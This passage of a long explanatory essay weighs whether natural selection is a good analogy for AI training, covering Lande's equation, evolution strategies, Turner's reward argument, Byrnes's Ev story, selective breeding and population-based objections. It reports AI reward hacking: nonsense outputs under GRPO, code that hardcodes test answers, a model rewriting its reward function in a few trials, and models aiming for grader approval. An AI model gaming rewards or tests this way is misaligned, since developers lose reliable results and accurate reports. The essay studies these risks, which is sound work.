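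Mowshowitz argues that Pope's three conditions are far too strict. An inner optimizer could arise without anyone building it deliberately, and it would need only to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, not billions of times stronger. He adds that fitness has always limited human culture, as when celibate monastic movements stayed small, but that the limits worked better when culture changed slowly. Pope himself says AI progress could suddenly speed up if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks both look very much like humans working out how to teach other humans. Pope expects these speedups to be less abrupt than the human takeoff and easier to study in advance.

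In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, Pope answered that his own conditions describe only a takeoff with the same cause as the human one, and that AI could go wrong in other ways. Mowshowitz also argues that almost anyone would be less worried about AI if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, so the real history should make people more worried. Pope replies that evolution's wastefulness made a human takeoff nearly certain whether or not optimization generally tends to produce sudden jumps, so the takeoff is not evidence either way.

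Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a general tendency toward sudden jumps exists, and thinks such a tendency would have made the human takeoff certain. If the takeoff had a 10 percent chance without the tendency, learning that it happened raises the probability of the tendency from 30 to 81 percent. If the takeoff had a 90 percent chance without the tendency, the probability rises only to 32 percent. Pope's conclusion therefore requires great confidence in his account of culture, and the doubts about that history are a reason to be less confident in it.

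### Lande's equation and the gradient step

Defenders of the analogy also have a mathematical reply. The biologist Russell Lande derived an equation for how the average traits of a population change in one generation:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is a list of average trait values, such as people's average liking for sugar, and Δz̄ is the change in that list from one generation to the next. W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and ln is the natural logarithm, so a rise of 0.1 in ln W̄ means about 10 percent more offspring. The gradient, ∇, lists how fast ln W̄ rises as each average rises while the others stay fixed.

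G is the additive genetic covariance matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each trait. Its diagonal entries measure how much each trait varies because of genes whose effects add up, which is the variation that parents reliably pass on. The other entries measure how much the genes that raise one trait also raise another.

Suppose liking for sugar and curiosity are each measured on a scale where the standard deviation is 1. The diagonal entries of G are 0.4 for sugar and 0.5 for curiosity, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.2. If the slope of log fitness is 0.1 for sugar and 0 for curiosity, the average liking for sugar rises by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Average curiosity also rises, by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, even though it doesn't affect fitness, because some of the same genes affect both traits.

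Gradient descent changes parameters by −η∇E, where E is the error and η is the step size. The rule for selection also scales a gradient, but uses the matrix G instead of η. The minus sign appears only because engineers want less error, while selection favors more fitness. Plain gradient descent would have left curiosity unchanged, but many engineers use optimizers that rescale the gradient differently for each parameter, so the matrix isn't a very deep difference.

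The equation assumes that the inherited parts of the traits follow a bell-shaped (multivariate normal) distribution, and that children on average inherit the mean of their parents' additive genetic values. It also assumes that an individual's fitness depends on its own traits and not on how common those traits are, and that mutation, migration and chance do not shift the trait averages. Anyone who applies the equation over many generations must also assume that G stays roughly constant or track how it changes. Real populations often violate these assumptions. Aggression, for instance, may increase an individual's fitness when most others are peaceful but not when everyone is aggressive.

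A simpler model shows why blind trial and error follows a gradient. In it, a parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant that differs from it by a tiny random amount δ, and only one of the two survives. The mutant survives with a probability of about 1/2 + k(∇f · δ), where f is fitness, ∇f · δ is the mutant's advantage and k measures how strict selection is. The lineage's average movement is δ multiplied by this probability, averaged over all mutations. The 1/2 contributes nothing because mutations in opposite directions cancel out, which leaves kC∇f, where C is the covariance matrix of the mutations. The lineage therefore climbs the fitness slope on average, even though nothing in the process calculates that slope.

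This result is too general, because almost any search that takes tiny steps and favors the better-scoring ones will drift along the gradient. So close to the starting point, the slope is the only information about direction. The result also describes only the average step, while the size of the steps and the pattern of random error can differ a great deal between the two processes.

A shared direction also doesn't determine which goals form. Lande's equation describes changes in the averages of inherited traits, which affect fitness through a whole life of growth and learning, while gradient descent changes the parameters of one network. Even two runs of the same process on the same data can end with different goals, as happened in the maze when training began from different values of *a* and *b*. The equation is a fair answer to the claim that selection and gradient descent have nothing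 in common, but an engineer can't use it to predict whether a system will pursue the exit or the arrow.

### Whether the intended goal is available to training

A more important difference, which Carlsmith points out, is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Suppose the maze example has a third parameter, *c*, which is the weight the system gives to an internal signal that means "the designers want the system to go here". If the network has no such signal, changing *c* doesn't affect the error, so the slope is zero and training never raises *c*. Selection likewise could not make early humans desire fitness, because neither genomes nor ancestral brains contained a concept of fitness that a mutation could connect to desire.

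If the network has the signal, with a value of 1 at every exit, then *a*, *b* and *c* rise together from zero to 1/3 each. If the signal is three times as strong, with a value of 3, its slope is three times as steep. The signal ends up supplying 9/11 of the exit's rating, and the exit and arrow cues supply 1/11 each. Language models resemble the network that has the signal, because they learn about human intentions from text. How strong that signal is compared with the competing cues is an empirical question.

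Understanding a goal is different from having it. In the maze, the signal could be perfectly accurate while *c* was zero, and the system would then have accurate information about where its designers wanted it to go but not use it. Biologists have understood inclusive fitness since the 1960s, and they still use contraception as other people do. This is a limited precedent for AI, because humans developed the concept long after selection had built their drives, and selection has had almost no time in the few generations since to tie the concept to motivation. AI developers, by contrast, can train a model that already has the concept.

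*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that AI systems will care about correlates of the training signal "in weird and specific ways", rather than about what people ask of them or train them to care about. But if a model represents its developers' intentions, those intentions are also a correlate of the signal, probably a strong one. The prediction needs a reason why training would favor weirder correlates.

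One possible reason is that a model able to describe what its developers want can also work out what the graders will approve. These are usually the same. But when graders make mistakes, as the judges of the simulated claw did, a model that aims for approval scores higher, and training strengthens that aim at the expense of the intended one. Natural selection never had this problem because it depends on how many offspring actually survive, which an organism can't fake.

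Asking a model about its goals can't establish what they are, because developers trained it to give friendly answers. Barnett and colleagues object that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of having poisoned them. They are right that the mere possibility of malice is not evidence of it. But the only reason to discount the AI's answers is that developers trained it to give them, and nobody trained the coworker by rewarding cookies.

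### Training language models with evolution strategies

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare an evolutionary method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same large language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a model in each round and added a little random noise to every parameter of every copy. They scored the copies' answers and then moved the original toward the copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse:

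θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

In this formula, θ is the list of parameters, N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise in copy *n*, Zₙ is how many standard deviations that copy's score is above or below the average, and α is the step size. The method never computes a gradient, but on average it follows one, for the same reason that the mutants did.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For a question asking for a primary color, the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward.

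GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols when training included no penalty, or only a small one (a weight of 0.01), for drifting away from the original model's behavior. At weights of 0.0167 and above, the nonsense stopped. Evolution strategies never produced it, even without such a penalty. Their better setting had an average reward of 0.919 over four runs, against 0.911 for the best GRPO setting, and changed the model's behavior about half as much.

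Qiu and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, evolution strategies evaluate a setting of the parameters by testing randomly altered versions of it, and a setting that produces gibberish of exactly the right length probably has nearby settings that don't. Second, GRPO picks each token partly at random, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that happens to earn a high reward. They say the underlying mechanism still needs much more study.

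If blind variation and selection were what made trained systems go wrong, the evolutionary method should have done worse here, but it did better. This is weak evidence against drawing lessons for AI from evolution's blindness. It doesn't test Pope's main objection, because evolution strategies change the network's parameters directly, without a genome or a lifetime of learning in between. The experiment also tells us little about the goals either model learned, because the nonsense resulted from a reward that didn't measure meaning.

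*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) later found that evolution strategies performed about as well as GRPO on the training task but steadily eroded the model's earlier skills and moved its parameters about 1,000 times as far. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) urges caution about this result, which came from one training task and one test of earlier skills. Large parameter movements can accompany forgetting, but nobody has established that they cause it. Still, two methods that earn similar scores can evidently leave a model in very different states.

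Reward hacking doesn't require changing a model's parameters. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left a model's parameters alone and used an automatic optimizer to rewrite its instructions for higher reward. In tasks with exploitable rewards, the optimizer produced instructions that described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behavior and kept the legitimate gains.

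## Learning within a lifetime and selective breeding as better comparisons

Critics of the evolution analogy have proposed learning in a single brain and the selective breeding of animals as better models of AI training than natural selection. The two comparisons lead to different conclusions about how likely an AI system is to pick up proxy drives.

### Learning in a single brain

Babies are born with some reward signals. Sweetness and a parent's attention feel good, and injury hurts. Over the following years, these signals help strengthen some connections in the brain and weaken others, and the baby grows into an adult who cares about particular people, causes and pastimes. In this comparison, the innate signals correspond to the training score, and the adult's values to the trained system's goals.

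In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes spells out the comparison using a program that learns to play *Pac-Man*. The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train and run the program, a human life corresponds to the training run, and an adult corresponds to the trained player. Natural selection corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings, such as the step size, that engineers could have picked by hand.

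Byrnes had already objected to the usual analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He argued that the brain is a learning algorithm, and that engineers write their learning algorithms instead of finding them by blind search.

Barnett and colleagues also prefer the brain comparison, because gradient descent and human learning both act directly on the network that produces behavior. They argue that a person raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will almost certainly come to consider it immoral too. They conclude that people do get what they train for, contrary to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter.

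The example is persuasive about what people profess, but the history of moneylending fits it less well. The medieval Church condemned lending at interest, and merchants who had grown up with that teaching found ways around it. One was the bill of exchange, which let a borrower repay a loan in another currency at an exchange rate that included the interest. As trade grew, many Christian countries made moderate interest legal, and the moral objection faded. Upbringing seems to have predicted people's stated beliefs well, their conduct less well and the beliefs of their distant descendants badly.

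The example also assumes an upbringing without any dissent. Twin studies usually find that growing up in the same home makes siblings only slightly more alike in adult personality, though it has a larger effect on religious affiliation. These studies compare homes within one culture, so they can't show how much the culture itself matters. They do suggest that parents, who control only part of a child's experience, have less influence than the moneylending example implies. AI developers control far more of what a model learns from, though nobody has read all of the training data.

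Buckman instead compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the text it is given. This fits some facts better. A person or a language model can learn a card game from a single explanation, whereas training a model takes trillions of words and starts from random parameters. Comparing training to learning within a lifetime is still better for explaining where goals come from, because a person's experience changes the brain connections that produce later behavior, while in-context learning leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

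### How reward shapes goals

Even if reward signals train the brain, most adults don't want the signals themselves, at least not above everything else. Byrnes, for instance, doesn't want to take cocaine, although it would stimulate his brain's reward system.

The AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar argument about AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). When engineers reward a system for putting away trash, Turner sees the reward as a tool that strengthens whatever internal routines led to it, such as those for recognizing trash and moving toward it, rather than as a statement of how good it is to have the trash put away.

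Suppose a robot picks up trash with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*h*)), where *h* is its only parameter. It starts at *h* = 0, so *p* = 0.5. A standard rule in reinforcement learning adds α × *r* × (1 − *p*) to *h* whenever the robot picks up trash, where *r* is the reward and α is the step size. If *r* and α both equal 1, the first success raises *h* to 0.5 and *p* to 0.62, and the second raises *h* to 0.88 and *p* to 0.71. The reward appears only in the training program, as a multiplier. Nothing in the robot represents reward, so the robot can't want it.

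A language model is more complex than this robot, and in a later review of the essay Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had argued that a system would form its main goals early in training, before it knew anything about reward, just as people value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can think about getting it from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. They have also read claims that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may come to behave that way themselves. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

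Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers tried to lead the model Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. AI systems more often cheat at the task, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers to a test instead of code that works them out. People call both behaviors reward hacking, but only rewriting the reward function targets the reward itself. Turner proposes testing systems by making them choose between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward. He would consider himself wrong if ordinary training produced a system that took the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal.

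Some critics reply that Turner's argument applies only to a narrow and mostly obsolete class of AI systems, and that humans and language models do pursue reward. Drug addiction is evidence for the critics' view, though many people never try an addictive drug, which supports Turner.

If Turner is right, a trained system ends up with goals that coincided with reward during training, which may or may not include what its developers intended. So the brain comparison also predicts proxy goals. It gives more reason for hope than the evolution analogy mainly because developers can directly influence which goals form through the training data and the reward.

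### The story of Ev

Byrnes accepts natural selection as an existence proof, but he thinks it is too unlike AI training to show what a particular training method will do. He replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. Ev represents the programmers of future AI systems, a human lifetime represents training, and adults represent trained systems that never quite stop learning.

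Ev first gives people a general ability to learn, then chooses reward signals to guide it. Pain discourages injury, and a sensor on the tongue makes sugary food rewarding, especially to someone who is hungry. She tests groups of humans in Africa as it was then, adjusts her design and sees that they reproduce well. Then she leaves them alone until 2025.

When Ev returns, some of what she finds is what she planned. People still like sweet things, eat when they are hungry and enjoy sex. She isn't surprised that they don't care about inclusive fitness as such, because nobody in her tests had heard of it. She even had some warning about drugs and birth control, since early versions of both existed during her tests.

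The details would still surprise Ev. People care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. They change the parts of her work they dislike, taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger or hormones to prevent pregnancy. She made novelty rewarding so that people would explore their surroundings, and they now explore video game worlds at home. Men don't bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors, as they would if they wanted what Ev wanted.

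Byrnes sees new pleasures such as ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl as triggering innate rewards more strongly and directly than what came before. An individual may resist them, but given enough time and technology, cultures often drift toward them. The social instincts behind friendship and kindness have so far been harder to trigger artificially, and Byrnes worries that AI companions will change this.

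Ev's design has another fault, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes in reward functions generally. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. To Ev, sweetness was only a sign of nourishing food, but she rewarded it as if it were valuable in itself.

The story avoids one of Pope's objections, that programmers plan and natural selection doesn't, because Ev plans too. But all of her surprises come from real history, in which natural selection produced the drives, so Byrnes has to assume that a thoughtful designer would have chosen much the same ones. He answers the complaint that Ev should have foreseen many of the surprises by saying that they look obvious only in hindsight and that some AI programmers will be careless too. His reply is plausible, and it makes Ev a good illustration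 of how a designer could fail, but the story isn't independent evidence that designers usually do.

Byrnes remains worried chiefly because humans changed their own surroundings. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, he says, without having received any new data. They think of ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on those. Over thousands of years this process produced contraception, ice cream and everything else Ev had never tested her design against. Other species surprise Ev as well, usually because the climate changes or a new competitor arrives, but none of them has transformed its own world so fast. An AI system that could make discoveries like this in any field would also keep creating situations that its developers had never tested. (In January 2025 Byrnes thought that no public AI system could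 do this to any significant degree, a judgment that has dated quickly, at least in mathematics.)

One reply to the analogy is that AI developers don't have to be away for 100,000 years, as Ev was. Byrnes gives this reply more weight than the suggestion that developers could test systems better before release, because he has seen a great deal of human behavior and still can't predict what future humans will value. One reader adds that Ev expressed her wishes through a few crude drives, while language models learn from court rulings, philosophy books and explicit rules of conduct. This difference makes Ev a worse guide to language models than to systems trained mostly by simple reward signals. Byrnes still leans toward pessimism because he doubts that good motives would survive repeated changes in what a system knows and can do.

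### Selective breeding

Unlike Ev, breeders stay to see how their animals turn out and choose which ones reproduce. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that natural selection is a weak comparison, mainly because people can shape AI training deliberately, and that animal breeding would be a better one. If someone bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, Christiano would expect them to stay that way across the range of behavior humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

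The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) develops the comparison with dogs. Breeders choose the conditions a dog lives in and the behavior that earns it offspring, much as AI developers choose a model's training text and its reward. The essay therefore considers it misleading to judge dogs by whether they would maximize their fitness in any environment. It asks how well they get along with people, and finds the result fairly reassuring. (In the biologist's sense, dogs were under selection for fitness all along. The breeders decided which dogs would have it.)

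Its account of dogs is broadly right but too simple. It says dogs have lived alongside humans for ten thousand years, but archaeologists have found a dog in Germany that was buried with two people about 14,000 years ago. People may have done little deliberate breeding for much of that time, and most modern breeds are less than two centuries old. One leading theory is that wolves that tolerated humans found more food near human camps, which would be natural selection in an environment that humans created unintentionally.

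The essay also claims that dogs have a strong oxytocin response to human faces, and that they have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Japanese researchers reported in 2015 that long mutual gazes raised oxytocin in dogs and their owners but not in hand-raised wolves. Later studies of oxytocin in dogs have had mixed results. Studies of dogs and wolves raised in the same way haven't consistently found less cortisol in the dogs. The evidence for lower stress hormones is better in foxes. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farm foxes for tameness in 1959, and after about a dozen generations their stress hormone levels were roughly half those of unselected foxes.

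The essay attributes dog attacks on humans mostly to breeds that people selected for aggression. But owner surveys have found some of the highest rates of aggression toward people in Chihuahuas and dachshunds, which nobody bred to attack people. A large genetic study in 2022 found that breed explained only about 9 percent of the differences in behavior between individual dogs. Dogs as a whole are still much safer company than wolves, which is enough to support the essay's main point.

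Breeding for one trait often changes others too, as Lande's equation predicts when the same genes affect both. The blog post *ai is not trained it is domesticated* mentions floppy ears and shorter snouts as accidental results of breeding for tameness, and warns that AI developers may likewise be selecting for things they can't see. The idea draws heavily on Belyaev's foxes, but biologists now dispute that evidence. His foxes descended from animals that Canadian fur farms had already bred for generations, so some of the odd traits may have been present before he began.

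Farm animals provide firmer examples. At eight weeks, chickens from a 2005 meat strain weighed more than four times as much as chickens from a 1957 strain on the same feed. But rapid growth stresses the birds' legs and hearts, and farmers have to ration breeding birds' food because birds that eat freely become too fat to reproduce well.

In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir dealt with another unwanted trait in laying hens, which pecked their cage-mates so badly that many died. He housed related hens together and selected whole families by how well they did as a group, so a hen gained nothing by harming her cage-mates. Annual deaths fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 9 percent in the fourth. Breeders can evidently fix a bad selection criterion quickly once they notice the damage.

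A study of Labradors comes closest to showing a proxy drive. In 2016 researchers at Cambridge reported a mutation that makes Labradors more interested in food. About a quarter of Labradors carried it, compared with roughly three quarters of the assistance dogs in the study. The researchers suggested that food rewards work best on hungry dogs, which then do well in training and go on to breed. If so, people who were selecting for helpfulness were partly selecting for interest in food. The two are hard to tell apart during training, but the difference shows when someone leaves food unattended.

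The dog essay allows for failures of this kind at a larger scale, such as superintelligent dogs replacing humans with ideal owners who love and play with them more. But it expects AI developers to do better than breeders, partly because language models already have a concept of human welfare. Developers also have an advantage over parents, who can't change what a child's brain finds rewarding, even when the child enjoys hurting people.

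These are good reasons to prefer breeding to natural selection as a comparison. Breeding shows that people can get roughly the behavior they select for and correct the mistakes they notice. But breeders have always been far cleverer than their animals, and no dog has deliberately behaved well in order to be allowed to breed. Christiano's forecast for minds far beyond the human level therefore goes well past anything breeders have tried.

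AI training resembles selective breeding in that people set the criterion and choose the environment, and it resembles learning in a brain in that it adjusts the strength of connections. The table compares breeding and learning with natural selection.

| | Natural selection | Learning in one brain | Selective breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | The genome | Connections between neurons | The genome |
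| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | Natural selection, through innate reward signals (Ev, in Byrnes's story) | The breeder |
| Who controls the environment | Nobody, although humans increasingly change their own | Parents and the wider culture in part, later the person | Mostly the breeder |
| Whether errors can be corrected | Only by further selection, usually over many generations | Partly, through teaching and experience, but the innate signals remain | Yes, often within a few generations, if the breeder notices and suitable genetic variation exists |
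| What it predicts about proxy goals | They are common and persist after they stop serving fitness | People come to want things that went along with reward, and upbringing influences which things | Animals mostly behave as the breeder wants, but some do so because of other drives, such as hunger |

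## The objection that human motives mostly survived modern life

Some critics dispute the usual account of human history, whereas most of the objections so far concern how well that history applies to AI. These critics argue that human motives survived modern technology largely intact, and that the human case is therefore, if anything, reassuring. The writer Kaj Sotala bases this argument on what people want, and the AI researcher Jacob Cannell bases a related one on the size of the human population.

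### Fitness as a measure of selection

The evolution analogy starts from the claim that natural selection shaped human brains according to one criterion, inclusive fitness. Sotala considers this misleading shorthand, arguing that selection targets particular traits, such as thick fur in a cold climate, and that fitness is only biologists' measure of how strongly selection favors them.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. In his simplified example, a single gene controls color, and each moth carries two copies of it, each either the light or the dark variant (allele). The breeder starts with 100 moths, and 60 percent of their alleles are light. The breeder lets all the moths with two light alleles breed, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark alleles. Each breeding moth passes on 100 alleles.

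| Moth's alleles | Number | Number that breed | Light alleles passed on | Dark alleles passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The original moths had 120 light alleles and 80 dark ones. The light allele's fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45, and the dark allele's is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The light allele's share rises from 0.6 to 5,400 / 8,000 = 0.675.

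The breeder cares only about lightness and never needs to calculate fitness. Sotala finds it odd to say that such a breeder is optimizing the moths for fitness, because whatever a breeder selects for has the highest fitness by definition. If the breeder reversed the rule to favor dark moths in the next generation, the light allele's fitness would drop from 45 to about 29.

Selection can also reverse direction in nature. Soot from English factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common, and light ones took over again when the air got cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection favored a collection of desires in humans, rather than a constant target that they could later abandon. People still want sex, children, food and the respect of others.

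He also argues that people have long put other things ahead of having children. Foragers kept their families small well before modern contraception, in some societies by infanticide, because parents on the move could not carry several young children. On his account, a couple who choose not to have a child today are weighing the same desires in different circumstances.

Sotala compares training an AI to care about people to evolution selecting humans to care about their offspring, which they still do. He thinks this care might last even better in an AI, because evolution gave humans many competing desires, while developers could train an AI for one thing throughout. Developers probably don't do this now, since they reward the same language model for passing tests, pleasing graders and following rules.

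### What would count as a failure

One critic replied that Sotala's breeder, unlike the birds, chooses a color, and the moths' chances of reproducing follow from that choice. In the wild, light moths spread when lightness helped them survive, and dark moths spread when darkness did, so "survive and reproduce" describes selection in both periods, while "be dark" describes it in only one.

AI training can have such shifting targets too. The critic's example was AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. A trick that beats weak opponents may earn rewards early in training, then lose games once opponents learn to counter it. Sotala objected that AlphaGo is still rewarded for winning, whereas selection can turn completely against a trait. Bacteria that produce a toxin, for instance, do well while their rivals are vulnerable but waste energy on it once all the survivors are immune. The critic seems to be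 right, because a trick that loses games is as useless to AlphaGo as the toxin is to the bacteria, and the broader criterion, winning or reproducing, hasn't changed in either case.

Another reader pointed out that selecting for fitness and selecting for particular traits are often the same process described in two ways. Any selection process favors all traits that produce the same results under the conditions where it operates. Evolution couldn't select for fitness "itself" instead of the drives that accompanied it. Likewise, a developer who rewards helpful answers can't avoid rewarding flattery that gets the same score.

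Defenders of the analogy can also accept that human motives survived, because they never claimed otherwise. In their standard example, the liking for sweetness stayed the same while its effect on reproduction changed. When the critic raised this point, Sotala distinguished two claims. He accepts that a drive can outlast the conditions in which it served its original function, and that an AI might therefore stop doing what its developers intended when conditions change. He rejects the stronger claim that human history is a good reason to expect the AI's behavior to become almost unrecognizable.

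The critic thought the milder claim was enough, because some drives barely specify any behavior. An urge to blink leads to blinking, but people moved by curiosity, altruism or the fear of death have to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and an observer might have thought that humans did not want to. Humans eradicated smallpox within two centuries of the first vaccine, acting on motives they had always had.

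This is a good reason not to infer stable behavior from stable motives. But eradicating smallpox is an odd example for a pessimist, since it both saved lives and improved human genetic fitness. New behavior is dangerous only if it comes from a motive that was already a poor stand-in for genetic fitness, and the example doesn't show how common such motives are.

Sotala's approach also risks defining failure out of existence. A critic of Cannell objected that there is no such thing as misalignment if someone can run a search, look at its most extreme result and then declare that the search was for that result all along. By that standard, the training of the maze-solving system that learned to follow green arrows would count as a successful attempt to make it follow green arrows.

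To avoid this, a person has to name the target before looking at the outcome. Sotala's list partly meets this standard, because a biologist could have predicted that selection would favor parents who care for their children. AI developers have intentions before training starts, but these need not match what they reward. The simulated claw, for example, learned exactly what its training rewarded and still failed to do what its developers intended.

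### The argument from population

Cannell judges evolution's success by results rather than motives. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he proposes something like the number of copies of human genes as the score. He says that if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. There are about 8 billion humans and probably fewer than 300,000 wild chimpanzees, which supports his estimate. He thinks critics who object that people don't consciously pursue fitness are faulting a design detail when only the score matters. He suspects that a brain built to calculate fitness would have scored worse.

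Cannell adds that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found traces of them, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or the ancestors of elephants, but they have found none. He acknowledges that human survival alone is biased evidence, because people would not exist if their own ancestors had failed in this way. The absence of ruins is meant to avoid this bias, since a surviving species could still find traces of others that failed.

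But a species that became intelligent and kept reproducing would also have built cities. The absence of ruins suggests that no earlier species became intelligent enough to build them, and if none did, there are no earlier cases from which to estimate a failure rate. That leaves Cannell, like Yudkowsky, with only the human case, and any human observer would find our species still alive.

The high population may also be temporary. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue with Cannell, the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre argues that people develop technology for their own reasons, and that the power it gives them happens to produce more copies of their DNA for a while. On this view, what people do when they have the power to choose shows what they want. Population growth since 1800 fits this account. The population rose from about 1 billion in 1800 to 8 billion in 2022 mainly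 because fewer people died young, while births per woman fell.

Cannell calls the word "temporary" circular, because using it assumes the disaster that the analogy is supposed to help predict. He wants to count only what has already happened. But there are reasons to expect a decline other than AI killing everyone. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak in the 2080s, and demographers can make such a forecast without assuming anything about AI. TekhneMakre replies that people's stated intentions are historical evidence about what they intend. Still, a population peak doesn't imply extinction, and nobody knows how long a decline would last.

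Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AI systems. People vary greatly in how much they care about descendants, but these differences average out in a large population, and he expects the same of AI systems. If a single system took over the world, he says, the better comparison would be one medieval person who gained magical powers and remade the world. He puts the chance that human genes would still do reasonably well in that case at 50 to 90 percent, and he concedes that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

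Averaging helps only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. Suppose each system's goals differ from the intended ones by an error with a standard deviation of 1, and any two systems' errors have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average error across N systems is then √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). For 10,000 systems, this is 0.01 if ρ is 0 and about 0.71 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, adding more systems hardly reduces it.

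In a comment under *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, Cannell says he expects AI systems' departures from human goals to be mostly selfish, which would set the systems against one another. That may be true of systems from rival developers. But thousands of copies of one model share the same parameters, and even rival developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods.

### Existence as the target

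The AI researcher Katja Grace uses a still broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023). She describes natural selection in its widest sense as favoring whatever tends to exist. This includes genes that copy themselves, but also memorable ideas, tools that people can easily copy and rocks that have settled at the bottom of a mountain. In her view, humanity may be doing astonishingly well by this standard, given that selection equipped people only with rough urges suited to life 200,000 years ago. She thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting for a very long time, but might well destroy itself first.

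Some readers objected that Grace had renamed group selection, the idea that evolution works for the good of a group. Selection can favor individuals who gain a larger share of a group even as they drive it to extinction. Others thought that the will to survive needed no special explanation, since staying alive and gathering resources help with almost any goal. If so, humanity's survival doesn't show that selection instilled survival as a goal. An AI system with goals its developers never wanted would probably be good at surviving too.

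One reader doubted that the dispute has an answer. Everything that selection has rewarded in animals so far was made of DNA. If people someday replaced their DNA with another material, observers could call this a total failure by the old criterion or a brilliant success by a more general one, and the historical record fits both criteria.

### Genes, species and motives

Much of the disagreement arises because people are judging different things. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, natural selection is about gene frequencies, not groups, species or even individuals, since no individual organism evolves. A gene's frequency is its share of the gene pool, so it can rise while the species declines.

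TekhneMakre described such a gene in the comments on Cannell's essay. For example, suppose carriers always have 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but once everyone carries the gene, crowding or conflict cuts every family's offspring by 20 percent. The gene still spreads because carriers have the advantage at every stage. A previously stable population then shrinks, with each generation 1.05 × 0.8 = 84 percent the size of the last one.

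Cannell replied that selection between larger groups can work against such genes, and that organisms have defenses against DNA that multiplies at their expense. TekhneMakre answered that competition within a species shaped human brains far more than competition between species did. If so, population size is a poor guide to what selection favored.

Gene frequency can't measure the success of humanity as a whole either, because the shares of a gene's variants always add up to 100 percent. It is more useful to ask whether people take their opportunities to increase the share of their own variants. Most don't, although Cannell points to men who have gone to great lengths to father children through sperm donation, some illegally.

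Whether people want to pass on their genes depends on what "gene" means. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), the blogger peralice argues that the relevant gene is the unit of heredity behind a trait, not a particular molecule. Animals don't fill their bodies with spare copies of their DNA, though this would take few resources, and human red blood cells discard theirs. The blogger therefore argues that anyone who hopes there will be people like themselves in the future wants to pass on genes, and that most people have this hope.

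A comment under *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that people don't value copying their traits as an end in itself. The answers to Yudkowsky's chromosome poll also support this, though they may be weak evidence.

| Standard | What success would mean | Verdict on humans | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | People do what most increases their own variants' share | Poor, with a few exceptions | A system keeps doing what scores best by the training measure |
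| Species | There are many humans | Very good so far | AI systems as a group leave humanity better off |
| Motives, judged against fitness | People want their genes to spread for its own sake | Poor, unless a general wish for similar descendants counts | A system wants what the score measured |
| Motives, judged against selected traits | People still want sex, children, food and standing | Good | A system keeps whatever wants training gave it |

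Sotala reaches his favorable conclusion by the last standard, but that standard offers AI developers the least reassurance, because a system could keep its wants perfectly and still want the wrong things. The species standard is closer to what most people care about, which is whether AI turns out well for humanity. But we can learn little from it about any particular system, and that matters a great deal if one system could gain control.

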